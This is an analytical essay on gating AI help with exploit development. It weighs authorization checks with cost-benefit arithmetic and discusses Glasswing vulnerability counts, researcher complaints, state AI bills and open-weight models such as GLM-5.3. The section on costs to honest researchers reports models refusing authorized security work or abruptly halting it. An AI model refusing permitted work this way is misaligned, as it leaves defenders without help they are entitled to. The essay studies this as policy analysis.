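A trusted access program could easily publish how many applications it receives and refuses, but those counts would be hard to interpret. A 98% approval rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that few unsuitable firms apply. Also publishing the results of planted applications would help outsiders tell which.

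## Does checking authorization prevent more harm than it causes?

A developer that knew its reviewers' exact error rates would still have to decide whether checking authorization was worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 people apply for help with exploits, 20 of them are malicious, and reviewers approve 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. The reviewers would approve 2 attackers and reject 18, but they would also reject 499 honest people, or about 28 for every attacker stopped.

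Let V be the value the unlocked model adds to one honest person's security work, and let D be the extra damage one attacker would do with it. Admitting everyone is worth 9,980V − 20D, the gate is worth 9,481V − 2D, and refusing everyone is worth nothing. The table gives the results when V is 1.

| Damage by one attacker (D) | Admit everyone | Use the gate | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,780 | 9,461 | 0 |
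| 100 | 7,980 | 9,281 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10,020 | 7,481 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −190,020 | −10,519 | 0 |

The gate beats admitting everyone once an attacker does more than about 28 times as much harm as a defender does good. It beats refusing everyone until that ratio reaches about 4,740. The range is wide enough to be useful to a developer that can only guess at D and V.

Waiting for a decision narrows this range. If access lasts a year and each admitted person spends the first two weeks waiting, they lose 2/52 of their work. Across 9,481 people, that is a loss of 365V, nearly three quarters of the loss from rejections. Including it raises the lower threshold from 28 to 48.

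The two attackers who get in may also be the most dangerous of the 20, because a group with money and patience can set up a convincing company. If those two would have done half of all the damage, the gate prevents only the other half. The harm from rejecting a defender also varies. If the gate rejects one of forty teams that study the same web browser, another team will probably find the same flaws, but if it rejects the only person who looks at an obscure hospital program, the flaws there may go unfixed for years.

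### What Glasswing's counts measure

Nobody has measured D or V, but Anthropic has published figures on what defenders found with restricted models. According to The Hacker News, the company counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July 2026, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical so far. Only some of the partners supplied survey data, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

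Restricted models seem to find flaws that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. But the same update reports that customers of a code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. A rejected defender can still use a generally available model and loses only the additional benefit of the restricted one, so V is smaller than Glasswing's totals suggest.

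A flaw also stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Outsiders can follow this process for open-source software through a ledger and a dashboard that Anthropic publishes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the ledger and dashboard as they stood on November 2.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
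| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Some projects asked for unchecked reports, so not every flaw went through every stage. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the possible flaws, a total equal to about 12% of the number reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". Its lower figure of 217 fixes counts only the flaws that the ledger marks as fixed and omits other repairs on Anthropic's dashboard. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The open-source record, the only part outsiders can check, is therefore a poor guide to Glasswing as a whole.

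Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2% applies only to the flaws that outside firms checked, and it counts duplicates as valid. Claude's severity ratings also tend to be too high. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

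VulnCheck has found signs of real attacks on only two of 442 publicly numbered flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The low count could mean that the danger was overstated, as VulnCheck argues, or that maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them.

Human review now limits the work of finding and fixing software flaws more than the models' abilities do. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) concedes that it has not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

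Even a perfect count of repairs would measure only what defenders do when a developer gives them access. It would not include the damage prevented by denying access to other people, which goes unrecorded because it never happened.

### Costs to honest researchers

Rejected applicants are only some of the people harmed. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, draws on TechCrunch interviews with security researchers about safeguards that block them even when they have the product owner's permission. Some people in the industry complain that even after vetting, a model may answer a request in detail one day and refuse the same request the next. An employee of a smartphone component maker that had no trusted access said the model stopped work as soon as it recognized a security task.

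Chris Anley, chief scientist at the testing firm NCC Group, said that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Refusing to help with exploits can therefore make bug reports worse, because a researcher who can't demonstrate a flaw may still report it and leave the maintainer to find out whether it is real.

In an emergency, delay can matter more than the final decision. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that each refusal during a live attack sends an analyst back to working by hand, while the attacker loses no time. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, is describing its own profession's frustration and does not measure the delay. But the complaint is credible, because defenders routinely take apart malicious software, and a filter is likely to catch requests for help with that work.

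Individuals fare worst under the formal rules, because both companies largely reserve help with exploit development for organizations. Anthropic aims to complete Red Team reviews for eligible organizations within two weeks, but it is currently missing that target. The wait will matter more from January 2027, when the company will normally give software makers 30 days to deal with serious flaws it reports before it publishes them. A software maker that waited two weeks for its own red team to get access would use almost half of that time.

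Approved users give up privacy by sending the developer identity documents and usually letting it keep their conversations. Antipov notes that a previously unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, said the company prefers to look for flaws and write exploits with models on its own computers. Someone with similar concerns about secrecy may never apply, and so would not be counted among the 499 honest people the gate rejects in the example.

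### Ten state bills without a safe harbor

Legislation may give developers another reason to refuse. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law. The review found that none of the ten makes a researcher liable for anything. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized research, meaning a rule that would stop a developer from treating an authorized test as misuse.

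Michigan's bill lists any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, without mentioning permission. Connecticut's law more carefully defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs data or a system. Under that definition, Ruiz's agreed test of the retailer's server is not a cyberattack.

No ordinary penetration test would cause harm close to the scale these bills address. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io therefore presents the effect on research as an inference. A company that must document how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to check for permission first. Developers were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted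 the bills, so any added effect may be small.

Federal protection is also weak. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith researchers, but researchers can't enforce that policy in court. Disclose.io wants each state to add a sentence to its law clarifying that developers don't have to restrict research on systems the user is authorized to test. A developer could then use that sentence and a signed grant from the retailer to show an auditor why it had answered Ruiz.

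### Attackers can download a model instead

Even if every program rejects an attacker, they can still use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer publishes the parameters. If that model is good enough, checking authorization inconveniences honest people while barely slowing the attacker.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, released such a model, GLM-5.3, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced 50 exploits in 410 attempts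 on one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 therefore nearly matched Anthropic's first restricted model, but not the stronger Mythos models released since.

The change was quick. Just after Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi 2.7 Code, Lawfare could still write that open-weight models helped expert attackers work faster but could not run a fully automated campaign on request.

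The objection is weaker than it seems because rejected defenders can download the same models. Suppose an open-weight model can replace 80% of what the restricted one offers. If only attackers switched to it, the gate would prevent only a fifth as much damage, and it would be justified only if an attacker did about 139 times as much harm as a defender does good. If defenders switched too, they would also lose only a fifth as much, and the required ratio would return to 28.

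The answer therefore depends largely on who can switch models more easily. Criminals can run a Chinese model without an employer's approval, which a bank's security team might need. But Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that the restrictions are already pushing law-abiding specialists toward models such as GLM.

Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. It is fairly weak evidence of safety, because a model running on an attacker's own computer sends no record to its developer, and victims rarely learn which tools an attacker used.

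### What a delay is worth

Fasano and colleagues argue that the restrictions on Mythos Preview were justified because they gave defenders time to find flaws before attackers had a similar model. The benefit depends on how many flaws people fix in that time.

Suppose the head start lasts 150 days and users take 30 days to install a patch once it is released. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a flaw reported on the first day is closed on day 44, which is 106 days before attackers get a comparable model. If nobody reviews the report for the first 120 days, the flaw is closed on day 164, two weeks after attackers get that model.

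Mozilla has paid engineers and can update browsers automatically, so it could make good use of such a delay. A volunteer with a hundred unread reports or a power company whose equipment takes a year to replace may get little from it. A gate protects these slower defenders only if somebody also pays for reviewers, patches and installation.

Individual flaws are also staying secret for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company is cutting its usual disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. According to VulnCheck, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the true rise was probably less sudden.

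As long as open-weight models remain months behind, restricting each new model gives defenders another head start of a few months with abilities that most attackers lack. But each head start is worth less if attackers can already do enough damage with older models.

### Four ways to set access

A developer can promote access to a capability, manage it, or deny it by default. The stricter choices make more sense as the possible harm grows, and the same company can reasonably choose differently for finding flaws and for writing exploits.

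Releasing a model to everyone gives the widest access. No one is wrongly rejected or has to wait in a queue, and if the weights are open, researchers can keep clients' secrets on a private machine. This makes sense when attackers can already get the same help from an equally good open model. It is much riskier when the model has a new ability to build exploits, because a developer can tighten authorization checks that prove too loose but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

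OpenAI says it aims to manage access while making the tools "as widely available as possible". Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Identity checks suit this aim because they are easy to repeat for thousands of people and let in small defenders whom a hand-picked list would miss. But they don't stop people who prove who they are and intend harm. OpenAI reserves most Red access for organizations, which suggests that it doesn't consider proof of identity enough for the most dangerous help.

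Anthropic at first denied access to almost everyone. In May 2026 it argued that no company had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos safely, and it had admitted only about 50 partners. It then added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. In August it put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product and announced that the model would come to partners' security tools. In October it opened applications for its three tiers. Expanding access in steps lets a developer learn from a small group before an error can affect thousands of users. But the people who wait longest tend to have the fewest resources. Axios pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, so the first companies admitted also gain an advantage over their rivals.

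The case for refusing everyone rests on the bottom row of the first table, where even two attackers do more harm than thousands of defenders can offset. A model that refuses everyone needs no verifier and has no special accounts for thieves to steal. For ordinary exploits, this policy looks excessive as long as attackers have GLM-5.3, because defenders would lose the best tools while criminals kept one that nearly matches Mythos Preview. It would be easier to justify for a capability that no open model has and that could disable a power grid.

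A developer that refuses defenders access to a model can still help them by running the model and sharing the results. Anthropic's OSS Scanner runs a restricted model on open-source projects that sign up and sends their maintainers reports of flaws. According to Cornelißen, projects have asked for and received nearly 5,000 reports that no person had checked. The service wouldn't help Ruiz, because a scan of public code can't show whether the retailer set up its own server safely.
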